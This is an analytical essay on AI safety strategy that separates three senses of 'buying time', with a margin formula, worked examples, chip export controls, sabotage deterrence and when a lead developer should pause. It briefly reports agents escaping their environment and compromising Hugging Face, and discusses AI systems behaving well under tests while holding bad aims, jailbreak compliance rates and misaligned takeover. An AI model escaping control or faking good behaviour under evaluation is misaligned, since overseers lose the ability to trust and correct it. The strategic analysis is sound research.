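# Three meanings of buying time in AI safety strategy

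## What "buying time" can mean

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. People in the field often defend a measure by saying that it "buys time". They have said this of measures as different as giving talks at AI companies, making a deal between the United States and China, and using AI systems to develop technology for verifying such a deal. The phrase can mean that a measure slows rival developers, slows one's own frontier work, or speeds up safety work and defenses relative to capabilities. Some of these measures can leave safety researchers with no extra months to work.

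### Why time might run short

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their day. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their capability work makes systems able to do more, through larger training runs, better algorithms and better data. The target is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Superintelligence would go well beyond that.

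Safety work covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), monitoring what systems do, and limiting the damage a badly aligned system could cause. Defenses such as stronger computer security or earlier detection of new diseases also count, because they help no matter which developer's system causes harm.

There are reasons to expect safety work to take longer than capability work, though nobody has shown that it must. Capability gains are often easy to check: a programmer finds out within minutes whether a model's code runs, and a developer can train on that signal repeatedly. Testing whether a system will behave well once it is more capable than its overseers is much harder, because a system with bad aims and enough understanding of its situation would behave well in the test too. Safety research may also involve a lot of serial work, meaning steps that must be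 done one after another, which adding researchers would not shorten. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow for the job. As he puts the basic case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity, and they fail if they lack that time at any stage.

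Some people inside the companies think the shortage is close. Axios reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios connects his worry to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from someone at a company that profits from speed, though it is one researcher's judgment. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) presents the similar view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasts and scenarios. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current trajectory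 does not leave enough.

AI that speeds up AI research leaves even less time. Capability work consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and AI systems can do a growing share of that. If each generation of systems shortens the work on its successor, a step that once took a year might take months, and a later one weeks. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a statement in which Anthropic supports an open letter by employees of frontier developers. In the statement, the company says its own research on recursive self-improvement points to a need for tools to pace frontier development deliberately, so that society can prepare.

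The same systems can also supply AI labor for safety, meaning research, engineering and other work that AI systems do instead of people. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is very important for this reason. He adds that even if AIs do most or all of the alignment work, how much time they have still matters. Parts of the problem also lie outside research labs. A model that writes better code does not make a legislature pass a bill sooner or two governments trust each other sooner.

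### Two texts, one phrase

In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published a post on the forum LessWrong urging 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers to work on "buying time" instead of technical alignment. They meant delaying AGI, no matter who builds it. They argued that AGI would come later if talks, papers and safety tests made the leading labs more worried and gave them concrete precautions to take. A one-year delay would give the whole alignment community an extra year.

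The 2026 alignment roadmap by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen advises a single company that takes the risks seriously and leads its competitors by one to twelve months. For that company, buying time means using AI labor to gain more lead time, which it can then spend on safety. The AI labor can go to tasks ranging from verification technology to military research, and it can extend the lead directly or by making governments more willing and better able to do so.

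The 2022 post is about the months until anybody builds AGI, while the roadmap is mostly about how many months the leader is ahead of the next developer. Larsen co-wrote both, so the difference can't be explained by two camps using the phrase differently.

The roadmap is also a supplement to *AI 2040* (2026), which has yet another emphasis. In this scenario by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the method as slowing the research timeline, forcing more transparency from the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A, and 80,000 Hours summarizes it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development that buys time to solve alignment. The roadmap assumes a worse situation for its company. In the Alignment Forum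 discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors explains that the roadmap takes the perspective of a "Plan C", with much less lead time. "Buying time" therefore means a ten-year delay that two governments arrange in the scenario, but a few months' advantage for one company in the roadmap.

A single list can mix the meanings too. *Ways to buy time*, the follow-up to Larsen and his co-authors' 2022 post, includes an outside safety test that catches a model deceiving people, so that the developer who ran the test is slowed by holding the model back. A publication policy that keeps capability insights out of papers slows anyone who would have built on them, including rivals. Larsen and his co-authors also want researchers to try to break the alignment methods that labs plan to rely on. This is meant to buy time by making lab researchers more cautious when they see a favorite method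 fail. But they mention that it also helps alignment researchers learn which plans deserve their effort, which could speed up safety work without slowing anyone.

### Three dates and a margin

The quickest way to tell these apart is to ask which date a measure moves. Let the danger threshold be the level of AI capability at which inadequate safety work could lead to catastrophe. A rival is any other developer who could reach dangerous capability, seen from the actor whose choices are under discussion. (That actor is usually a company. For a government, "own" would cover the developers in its country and "rival" those abroad.) There are then three dates to keep track of:

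- The **own date** is when the developer in question would cross the danger threshold.
- The **rival date** is when its nearest rival would cross it.
- The **ready date** is when safety work and defenses would be good enough for a developer to cross it without catastrophe.

Slowing rivals moves the rival date later, but if the nearest rival falls back far enough, another becomes the nearest and sets the date. Slowing one's own frontier work moves the own date later. Speeding up work on safety and defenses moves the ready date earlier.

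Some familiar terms combine these meanings. In a joint slowdown, two or more developers or states slow down together, by agreement or under a common rule, which moves both the own date and the rival date. AI 2040 proposes this, and the 2022 post expresses a similar hope. Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" for steering or holding back AI development when safety requires it, and distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that requires several. The roadmap's request for more lead time mainly concerns the rival date. A company can also widen its lead by developing AI faster, but that brings its own date forward.

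The ready date is the hardest of the three to estimate. Charts of model performance don't show it, and safety research does not advance by the same amount every year. Larsen and colleagues expected the years just before AGI to be the most productive, since the field would have more researchers, a better grasp of the problem, and near-AGI systems to study. They guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could plausibly be worth five to ten times a year of such research in 2022. Extending today's pace of safety research in a straight line could therefore place the ready date much too late, or too early if the hard problems turn out to come last.

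What matters for safety is whether the ready date comes before anybody crosses the threshold. Hence the margin:

**margin = min(own date, rival date) − ready date**

The "min" means the earlier of the two dates. A positive margin means that safety work is good enough before the first developer crosses, while a negative one shows how many months too soon that developer crosses. The earlier date is the right one because one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe if safety work is inadequate.

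A developer's lead is a separate quantity:

**lead = rival date − own date**

The lead does not appear in the formula for the margin. Two developers who are tied can have the same margin as two who are five years apart, if the first crossing and the ready date are the same in both cases. Much of the confusion about buying time comes from treating a gain in the lead as if it were already a gain in the margin.

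### A worked example

Suppose a developer will cross the danger threshold in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 18, and safety work will be good enough in month 24. All numbers in this example are invented. The first crossing is in month 12, so the margin is 12 − 24 = −12 months, which means safety work is ready a year too late. The lead is 18 − 12 = 6 months.

| Change | Own date | Rival date | Ready date | Margin | Lead |
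| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 18 | 24 | −12 | 6 |
| Delay the rival by 6 months | 12 | 24 | 24 | −12 | 12 |
| Delay oneself by 6 months | 18 | 18 | 24 | −6 | 0 |
| Delay oneself by 12 months | 24 | 18 | 24 | −6 | −6 |
| Delay the rival by 6 and oneself by 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay both by 12 (joint slowdown) | 24 | 30 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Double the speed of safety work | 12 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

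Delaying the rival by six months doubles the developer's lead, but the developer still crosses in month 12, a year before safety work is good enough. It can now slow down for longer without losing first place, which may be very helpful, but only if it does slow down.

Delaying oneself by six months does add time, moving the first crossing to month 18 and improving the margin to −6. This is burning a lead, which means slowing down alone for as long as one can before a rival overtakes, and using the time for safety. Carlsmith points out that this adds only as much time as the lead contains, which might not be much if everyone is racing.

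The next six months of delay do not improve the margin. If the developer's own date moves to month 24, the rival crosses first, in month 18, and the margin stays at −6. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race. He does not dismiss it, partly because a developer who drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. In the terms used here, that research would help by moving the ready date, while the extra delay by itself moves only the developer's own date, which no longer determines when the first crossing happens. Larsen and colleagues had described a version of this problem in 2022, when they noted that slowing the more careful labs could let a less careful one build AGI first. They guessed then that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others led the less careful competitors by more than six months, but Larsen still considered this risk the strongest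 argument against the whole proposal.

Delaying the rival by six months and the developer by twelve brings the margin to 0, which neither delay does alone. Delaying the rival doesn't change the margin if the developer continues at full speed, but without it, the second six months of the developer's own delay wouldn't improve the margin. A joint slowdown of twelve months also brings the margin to 0 and preserves the developer's six-month lead, which is one reason a developer might accept a common rule when it would refuse to slow down alone.

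Doubling the speed of safety work from month 0 closes the gap without delaying anyone, because 24 months of work then take 12. If the doubling starts in month 6, the remaining 18 months of work take 9, so the ready date falls in month 15 and the margin is −3. Doubling the speed is also much harder than doubling the staff, because additional staff do not shorten serial work.

All of this follows one rule. Start from a lead of L months, where L is zero or more. Let the developer delay itself by x months, delay its rival by y, and bring the ready date forward by z. The first crossing then comes min(x, L + y) months later than before, and so:

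**gain in margin = min(x, L + y) + z**

If x is 0, the gain is z, however large y is. If y is 0, a developer's own delay counts only up to L. Months taken off the ready date always count in full. The developer in the example needs 12 more months, and it could gain them without delaying its rival by using up its six-month lead and finishing safety work by month 18 instead of month 24, which would require the work to go a third faster than planned.

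The arithmetic also shows what happens when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose it doubles the pace of capability work at both developers from month 0 and leaves the pace of safety work unchanged. The own date becomes month 6, the rival date month 9, and the margin −18. The lead also shrinks from six months to three, so the developer has less time to delay before the rival catches up. If AI doubles the pace of safety work too, the ready date becomes month 12 and the margin −6. This gap represents as much research as the original −12, because each month now contains twice as much, and the developer still crosses the threshold before its rival and before the safety work is ready. Speeding up both kinds of work by the same factor can never make a negative margin positive, so safety work has to gain on capability work. The general aim of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones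 is called differential technological development.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a single danger threshold, but there may well be several. Carlsmith's version of the basic case has stages, each of which needs its own safety work before the next begins. The roadmap distinguishes the lowest capability level at which a handoff of nearly all further safety work and strategic decisions to AI systems could work from the highest level at which people can still keep the systems under control. More ordinary dangers probably arrive earlier. The Hugging Face incident, which was not a catastrophe, involved systems that nobody calls superintelligent. Each threshold has its own three dates and its own margin, so a plan can buy enough time for one danger and come too late for another. For example, if AI systems become able to attack computer networks at scale in month 6 and network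 defenses are ready in month 9, the margin is −3, and a delay that begins in month 10 does not change it.

A single threshold also implies that every developer is equally dangerous once it crosses. In the table, delaying one's own work by six months or by twelve gives −6 either way, though the two developers arrive together in the first case and the rival arrives alone in the second. Someone who trusts the rival less will not consider those outcomes equal. In an invented example from Carlsmith, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence itself and at 60 percent if its competitor does. On those beliefs, it matters who is first as well as when, but the formula includes only the timing. Anyone who thinks the rival is much more reckless should therefore take the margin into account too.

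The example also treats the dates as known. In reality they are guesses, and this uncertainty restores some of the value of slowing a rival that seems to be behind. In another illustration, the developer's own date is still month 12, but the rival's is equally likely to be month 6 or month 30, so it still averages 18. The first crossing then comes in month 6 or month 12, which averages 9, and the average margin is −15 months. Delaying the rival by six months moves its possible dates to months 12 and 36. The first crossing then comes in month 12 either way, and the margin is −12 months. The delay gains three months on average, all from the case in which the rival was actually ahead. How much this is worth in practice depends on how unsure a developer is about its lead.

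The formula also assumes each date can change without affecting the others, although one developer's pace can change everyone's. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, argues that a leader's acceleration in AI often helps competitors catch up because knowledge leaks. In its example, Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

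A single ready date makes sense only if every developer near the threshold adopts the safety results in time. A developer in a hurry may decline to adopt them if they would slow it down.

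## Slowing rival developers

Delaying a rival developer requires taking away something it needs. A developer needs chips, algorithms that use them well, staff who know how to run a huge training project, and a government that doesn't prohibit the work. It can also skip much of the work by obtaining a model that another developer has already trained. Each measure against rivals affects only some of these inputs, and a rival can often make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

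### What each measure takes away

US export controls restrict sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects made by a handful of companies. Carlsmith also sees leverage in frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of compute (the computing power of such chips) from a very specific supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track where the chips are, partly through location features in the chips themselves, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states.

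A developer can slow its rivals by not publishing its algorithmic improvements. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that cut the cost of training, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. He also guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. As an illustration, at that rate keeping a twofold improvement secret would delay a rival by at most six months, a 1.2-fold improvement by about a month and a half, and a tenfold one by about 20 months. The delay is shorter if the rival finds the improvement itself, and Amodei credits DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with efficiency innovations of its own.

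Security protects trained models and know-how. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model and needs only enough chips to run it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the office chat program Slack is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Distillation copies a model without a break-in. The copier sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

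Developers can refuse to serve some customers. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if their majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions, wherever the companies themselves were located. Governments can also restrict access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that the department did not define.

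Laws can slow competitors by restricting what they are allowed to do. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the deployment of models that present unacceptable risks. Such a law can delay a competitor's release, but the competitor might still reach the danger threshold just as soon, because it could train the model and use it internally, where an AI that speeds up AI research would have much of its effect.

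### How far chip controls have delayed Chinese developers

US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed several times. According to Amodei, they have barred China from buying Nvidia's H100 since its release. The first controls, in 2022, still allowed the H800, which the government banned in October 2023, and the weaker H20 was still legal when he wrote. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that President Trump had decided to lift the ban on more advanced processors, though Brussels Report, a small news site, later noted that Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation was still banned. By June 2026 Congress was considering two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, which Amodei welcomed as a first step toward tighter controls.

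Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without controls, so the evidence on delay is indirect, such as comparisons of compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of product roadmaps which projects that the chips made by Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will have 4 percent of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These projections leave out any American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its restrictions.

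Amodei's fourfold yearly fall in cost gives a crude way to turn a shortage of chips into months. Suppose a rival has 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of r each year. The rival can then match today's frontier model after

**delay = ln k / ln r years**

With k = 11 and r = 4, the delay is about 21 months. If the rival's own chip supply also doubles every year, r is effectively 8 and the delay is 14 months. Both results fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls would secure. This illustration assumes that the rival learns of each new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If secrecy meant that the rival's costs only halved each year while its chip supply stayed the same, an 11-fold shortage would delay it by almost three and a half years. Distillation would shorten the delay, perhaps by a lot.

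Competitors' rough estimates give little sign that the gap between US and Chinese models is growing as fast as the chip numbers would suggest. Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older. A year later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put Chinese firms about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In May 2026 Anthropic said only that US systems were "at least several months" ahead.

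Chip controls cannot be the whole reason for even that gap. Amodei mentions reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, and guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. He thought DeepSeek was not much more constrained than they were. Some of its chips had been legal to buy, and chips keep working after a ban, so controls take years to reach full effect. Chinese developers are also short of money, as Anthropic acknowledges. If they would have drawn level without controls, the controls have set them back by roughly the whole gap. The setback is smaller if they would have trailed anyway, and larger if they would have overtaken the US.

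Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese developers getting round the controls. It notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US law does not prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. Amodei argued in 2025 that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. That limit does not apply to developers who rent access to chips, since they do not need to hide anything.

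The evidence of evasion is specific enough to take seriously. But the explanation also suits supporters of controls, who can read a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow gap as proof that they need tightening. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) notes that the paper appeared while Congress was debating these rules. Statements that Anthropic cites from executives at Chinese labs are more persuasive. According to Anthropic, the executives name a shortage of compute as a chief constraint and attribute it to export controls.

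Critics object that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. A ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought American chips, so it could slow Chinese developers for some years and speed them up later. Whether that trade-off is good for safety depends on when AI reaches the danger threshold. If AI reaches it before Chinese chips catch up, the later speed-up doesn't matter for that threshold.

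Anthropic replies that the push for self-sufficiency was coming anyway, since Beijing's large chip programs began years before the controls, and that Chinese firms still lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. The programs' timing rebuts the claim that the controls caused the push, but the controls may still have strengthened it. Huawei's falling share doesn't settle whether they did, since Huawei could be growing quickly while Nvidia grows faster.

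### What the lead is for

Suppose, then, that controls do delay the rival. The argument that they thereby buy time for safety still has several premises:

- The rival's progress depends on the input that the controls deny.
- The rival cannot replace, smuggle, rent or steal enough of it before the danger threshold comes within reach.
- The leader responds by slowing down.
- Somebody uses the added months for safety work that needs them.

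The evidence on chips is relevant to how much a rival depends on them and how it can get around the controls. Advocates usually don't mention that the leader would also have to slow down. If it doesn't, slowing the rival only increases the leader's lead, as in the earlier worked example.

Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 illustrates this approach. In one scenario, the US has tightened its controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months; in the other, it has not, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 in both cases. Tighter controls would delay comparable Chinese systems until 2029 or 2030, and Anthropic values this delay as "breathing room" in which democracies set the rules and norms. The paper contains no commitment by American developers to slow down.

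Amodei's essay of January 2025 has the same structure. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips to build it, but not whether China would. If China did not, he thought the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. He described the goal as preventing authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. The essay does not mention slowing down, and a country that wants to use AI to extend its lead has a reason to speed up.

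In early 2026 Amodei connected a lead over rival developers with safety. Finviz, a financial website, quotes him telling Axios that cutting off the chip supply chain "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly." Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable but sees a path to "a slight moderation" compatible with a realist view of geopolitics. This gives limited support to the premise that a developer would use its lead to slow down. How much time that would add depends on what "slight" means. According to eWeek, Amodei and Hassabis were also willing to slow somewhat if Chinese firms agreed to do the same, though a developer with a large enough lead could slow without an agreement.

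By June 2026, Amodei was discussing chip controls in a section on leadership by democracies and compulsory testing in a separate section on public safety. The testing law could slow American developers, but he doesn't present it as the way to use the lead that chip controls protect.

A lead plausibly makes slowing down more likely, even if nobody promises to do it. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But this argument relies on a prediction about how people would behave with a lead, and a company with investors to satisfy may well use its lead for something other than slowing down.

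### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A threat of sabotage may force the leading developer to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state's project came close to superintelligence, other states would have reason to fear the result. A superintelligence under that state's control would leave them at the state's mercy, and one that nobody controlled would endanger everyone. They would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not attempt it.

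The means of slowing a rival start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected. They escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. When carried out, these attacks destroy chips or ruin models. If the threat alone is enough, it works by limiting what developers are permitted to do, because a government that fears an attack has to hold back its own developers.

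Each side threatens the other, so both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a reciprocal slowdown. In the formula, the leader's delay and the rival's delay rise together, much as in a joint slowdown but without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say this stalemate could postpone superintelligence, but they don't intend it to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* also finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt progress.

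Sabotage could start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the ladder of escalation in advance, improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and build data centers far from cities. They also propose inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that is only running a chatbot. But they want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack, and this conflicts with their advice to use covert methods that look like ordinary failures of a training run. If a government can't tell sabotage from a bug, sabotage may not deter it, and it may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate.

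*Against racing to AGI* also argues that if states protected their AI projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that full protection is practical. They estimate that underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and they suggest that states agree not to build them. They also claim that MAIM is already the default. Yet frontier developers in both the US and China have kept building stronger systems since their paper came out in March 2025. Either nobody has crossed the line that would provoke an attack, or governments do not believe the threat.

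### Rival to whom

The rival discussed so far has mostly been China, which reflects a government's point of view. For Anthropic, OpenAI is also a rival. For a campaigner who wants nobody to cross the danger threshold, every developer is a rival, and the campaigner has no date of their own for crossing it.

The difference matters most for laws. In an invented example, two American companies, A and B, would cross the threshold in months 12 and 15, and a Chinese developer, C, would cross it in month 20. Safety work will be good enough in month 24. A US law delays both American companies by six months.

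| Speaker | Rivals | Effect of the law, as the speaker sees it | Lead before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | B and C | Slows itself and one rival | 3 → 2 months |
| US government | C | Slows only its own side | 8 → 2 months |
| Chinese government | A and B | Slows both rivals | −8 → −2 months |
| Outside campaigner | A, B and C | Slows two of three rivals | None to measure |

The same law buys time partly in the first sense for company A, wholly in the second sense for the US government, and in the first sense again for Beijing. People who agree on every date can therefore disagree about whether it "buys time" or "gives up the lead". Its effect on the margin is the same for all of them. The law delays the first crossing by six months, from month 12 to month 18. If company A had slowed down alone, B would have crossed in month 15, so three of those six months come from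 binding B as well.

A national law can gain only limited time because it doesn't bind C. If the law held back A and B by 12 months, C would cross first, in month 20, and the gain would be eight months instead of 12. Chip controls that delayed C by four months would bring the gain back to 12. The best case for export controls as a safety measure is that they allow a domestic law to slow the leaders for longer before a foreign rival overtakes them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country, since one of the basic jobs of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't. He finds the international case harder because no international body plays the role of a national government.

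### Slowing the wrong developer

Some measures can slow careful developers more than careless ones. An appeal to hold back a model, or to stop publishing certain methods, works best on people who already worry about the risks. Domestic rules bind only domestic companies. If the careful developers are also ahead, such measures narrow their lead, which may leave more developers near the frontier with less time between them.

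This can do harm even when the margin improves. Suppose a careful developer would cross in month 12 and a careless one in month 15, and an appeal persuades only the careful one to wait six months. The first crossing then comes three months later, but the careless developer makes it. The appeal also takes away the lead of the developer more likely to slow down near the end, take on extra safety work and deploy its system cautiously. Removing a three-month lead does much less harm if the developer would never have used it for safety.

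The case for slowing rivals then depends on which developer is the careful one, and companies tend to name themselves. Anthropic offers some evidence for its view of Chinese developers. In 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These large differences concern disclosure and protection against misuse. They are weaker evidence of how a company would act if it had to choose between losing its lead and training a system it could not control.

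### The cost to later agreement

Measures that slow a rival against its will may also make it less willing to slow down by agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. Carlsmith compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to cooperate. In such a game, announcing that the other side is sure to defect can help cause it to defect. A Chinese official who reads Amodei's January 2025 statement that the US might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage" has little reason to expect the US to match Chinese restraint.

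Anthropic takes the opposite view, that a large American lead offers the best prospects for productive engagement with China on safety, as well as leverage to get cooperation. By June 2026 Amodei had added an incentive by proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world.

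What the US would accept in exchange for lifting a control probably matters more than how hostile the control looks. If the US would lift a chip ban in return for inspections of Chinese data centers, China has something to gain by accepting them. If the ban is meant to keep the US ahead, the US has no such trade to offer, because lifting the ban would defeat its purpose.

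## Slowing one's own frontier work

A cautious developer can slow its own frontier work without a treaty, a law or a rival's consent. Carlsmith calls this individual capability restraint and sees that independence as its main attraction. It also carries less danger of concentrating power, because nobody needs authority over anyone else's AI projects. How much time it adds depends on which part of its work the developer slows and what its rivals do meanwhile.

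### What a developer can slow

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good results. Delaying either stage moves the developer's own date later if further progress depends on the delayed run and the developer can't make up the lost time. Often the developer can make up some of it, because researchers can continue small experiments while a large run is on hold and may have a better algorithm by the time it starts. Suppose an eight-week delay led to improvements that later saved three weeks. The own date would then move by five weeks.

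Restricting internal use of a model delays a company's own date to the extent that the model speeds up research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Giving up that help entirely would therefore slow progress drastically. The rule Anthropic announced in November 2026 is much milder. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but researchers can still use older models.

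Suppose the older models let research go twice as fast as unaided work and the new one raises this to 2.2 times. Two weeks without the new model would then set research back by little more than a day. If the new model raised the pace to four times instead, the same two weeks would set it back by seven days. So the rule causes little delay while each model is a modest improvement, and much more if AI research starts to accelerate out of control, which Anthropic wants to prevent. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set research back by 30 to 45 days per model in the faster case.

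Holding back a public release does not by itself move the developer's own date, because a system can be dangerous before any customer has it. Indirectly, the developer loses revenue that could have paid for chips, and rivals lose a model they could have distilled, which may move the rival date later. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." That lead is in the models on sale, and Anthropic's lead toward the danger threshold need not have shrunk if its researchers were using Mythos during those months.

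A developer can also give capabilities a smaller share of its compute and staff. This moves the own date later for as long as the change lasts, and it moves the ready date earlier if the freed resources go to useful safety work. If progress were proportional to compute, a developer that was 12 months from the threshold and cut its capability compute by a fifth would need 15 months instead. These numbers are again invented. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

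### When to burn a lead

A developer that burns its lead has to decide when to stop. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap advises the leading company to stop late, for a reason that has to do with AI labor. Suppose the company can afford six months. If it stops scaling while AI labor makes safety research twice as fast, it gains a year's worth of unaided research. If it waits until AI labor makes that research five times as fast, the same six months yield two and a half years' worth. Researchers can also study the more capable systems directly. (The speeds are invented, and the advantage shrinks if AI labor turns out to be less help with safety than with capabilities.)

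Greenblatt and Larsen therefore recommend pausing at the lowest capability level at which a handoff to AI systems could work, and using most of the lead there. They would save the rest because the AI systems that take over will also need time to proceed carefully. Waiting until that level to pause means the company works with increasingly powerful systems before it has good grounds to trust them. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control earlier on in exchange for more time near the handoff. They would pause sooner if the techniques for containing a misaligned system seemed likely to fail before that point, or if the lead were long enough to pause both early and late.

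This requires a company to know roughly where the threshold is and how far behind its rivals are. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than their plan and keep scaling past the point where they should stop. They consider takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if a company followed the plan, because the time available is so short.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that frontier companies in the US are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slows down alone therefore has only a few months before another American company overtakes it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Lifland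 works at AI Futures Project, which advocates a long international slowdown, and no one can say with confidence when alignment research will be finished. But if he is even roughly right, using up a lead provides only a small part of the time needed.

### Dropping out of the race

A developer can also keep slowing after its lead has run out. Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out like this. The developer may think the risks of pressing forward are too high. It may decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if it expects someone else to do so anyway. It may hope to take a little pressure off the other racers, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow, without expecting them to.

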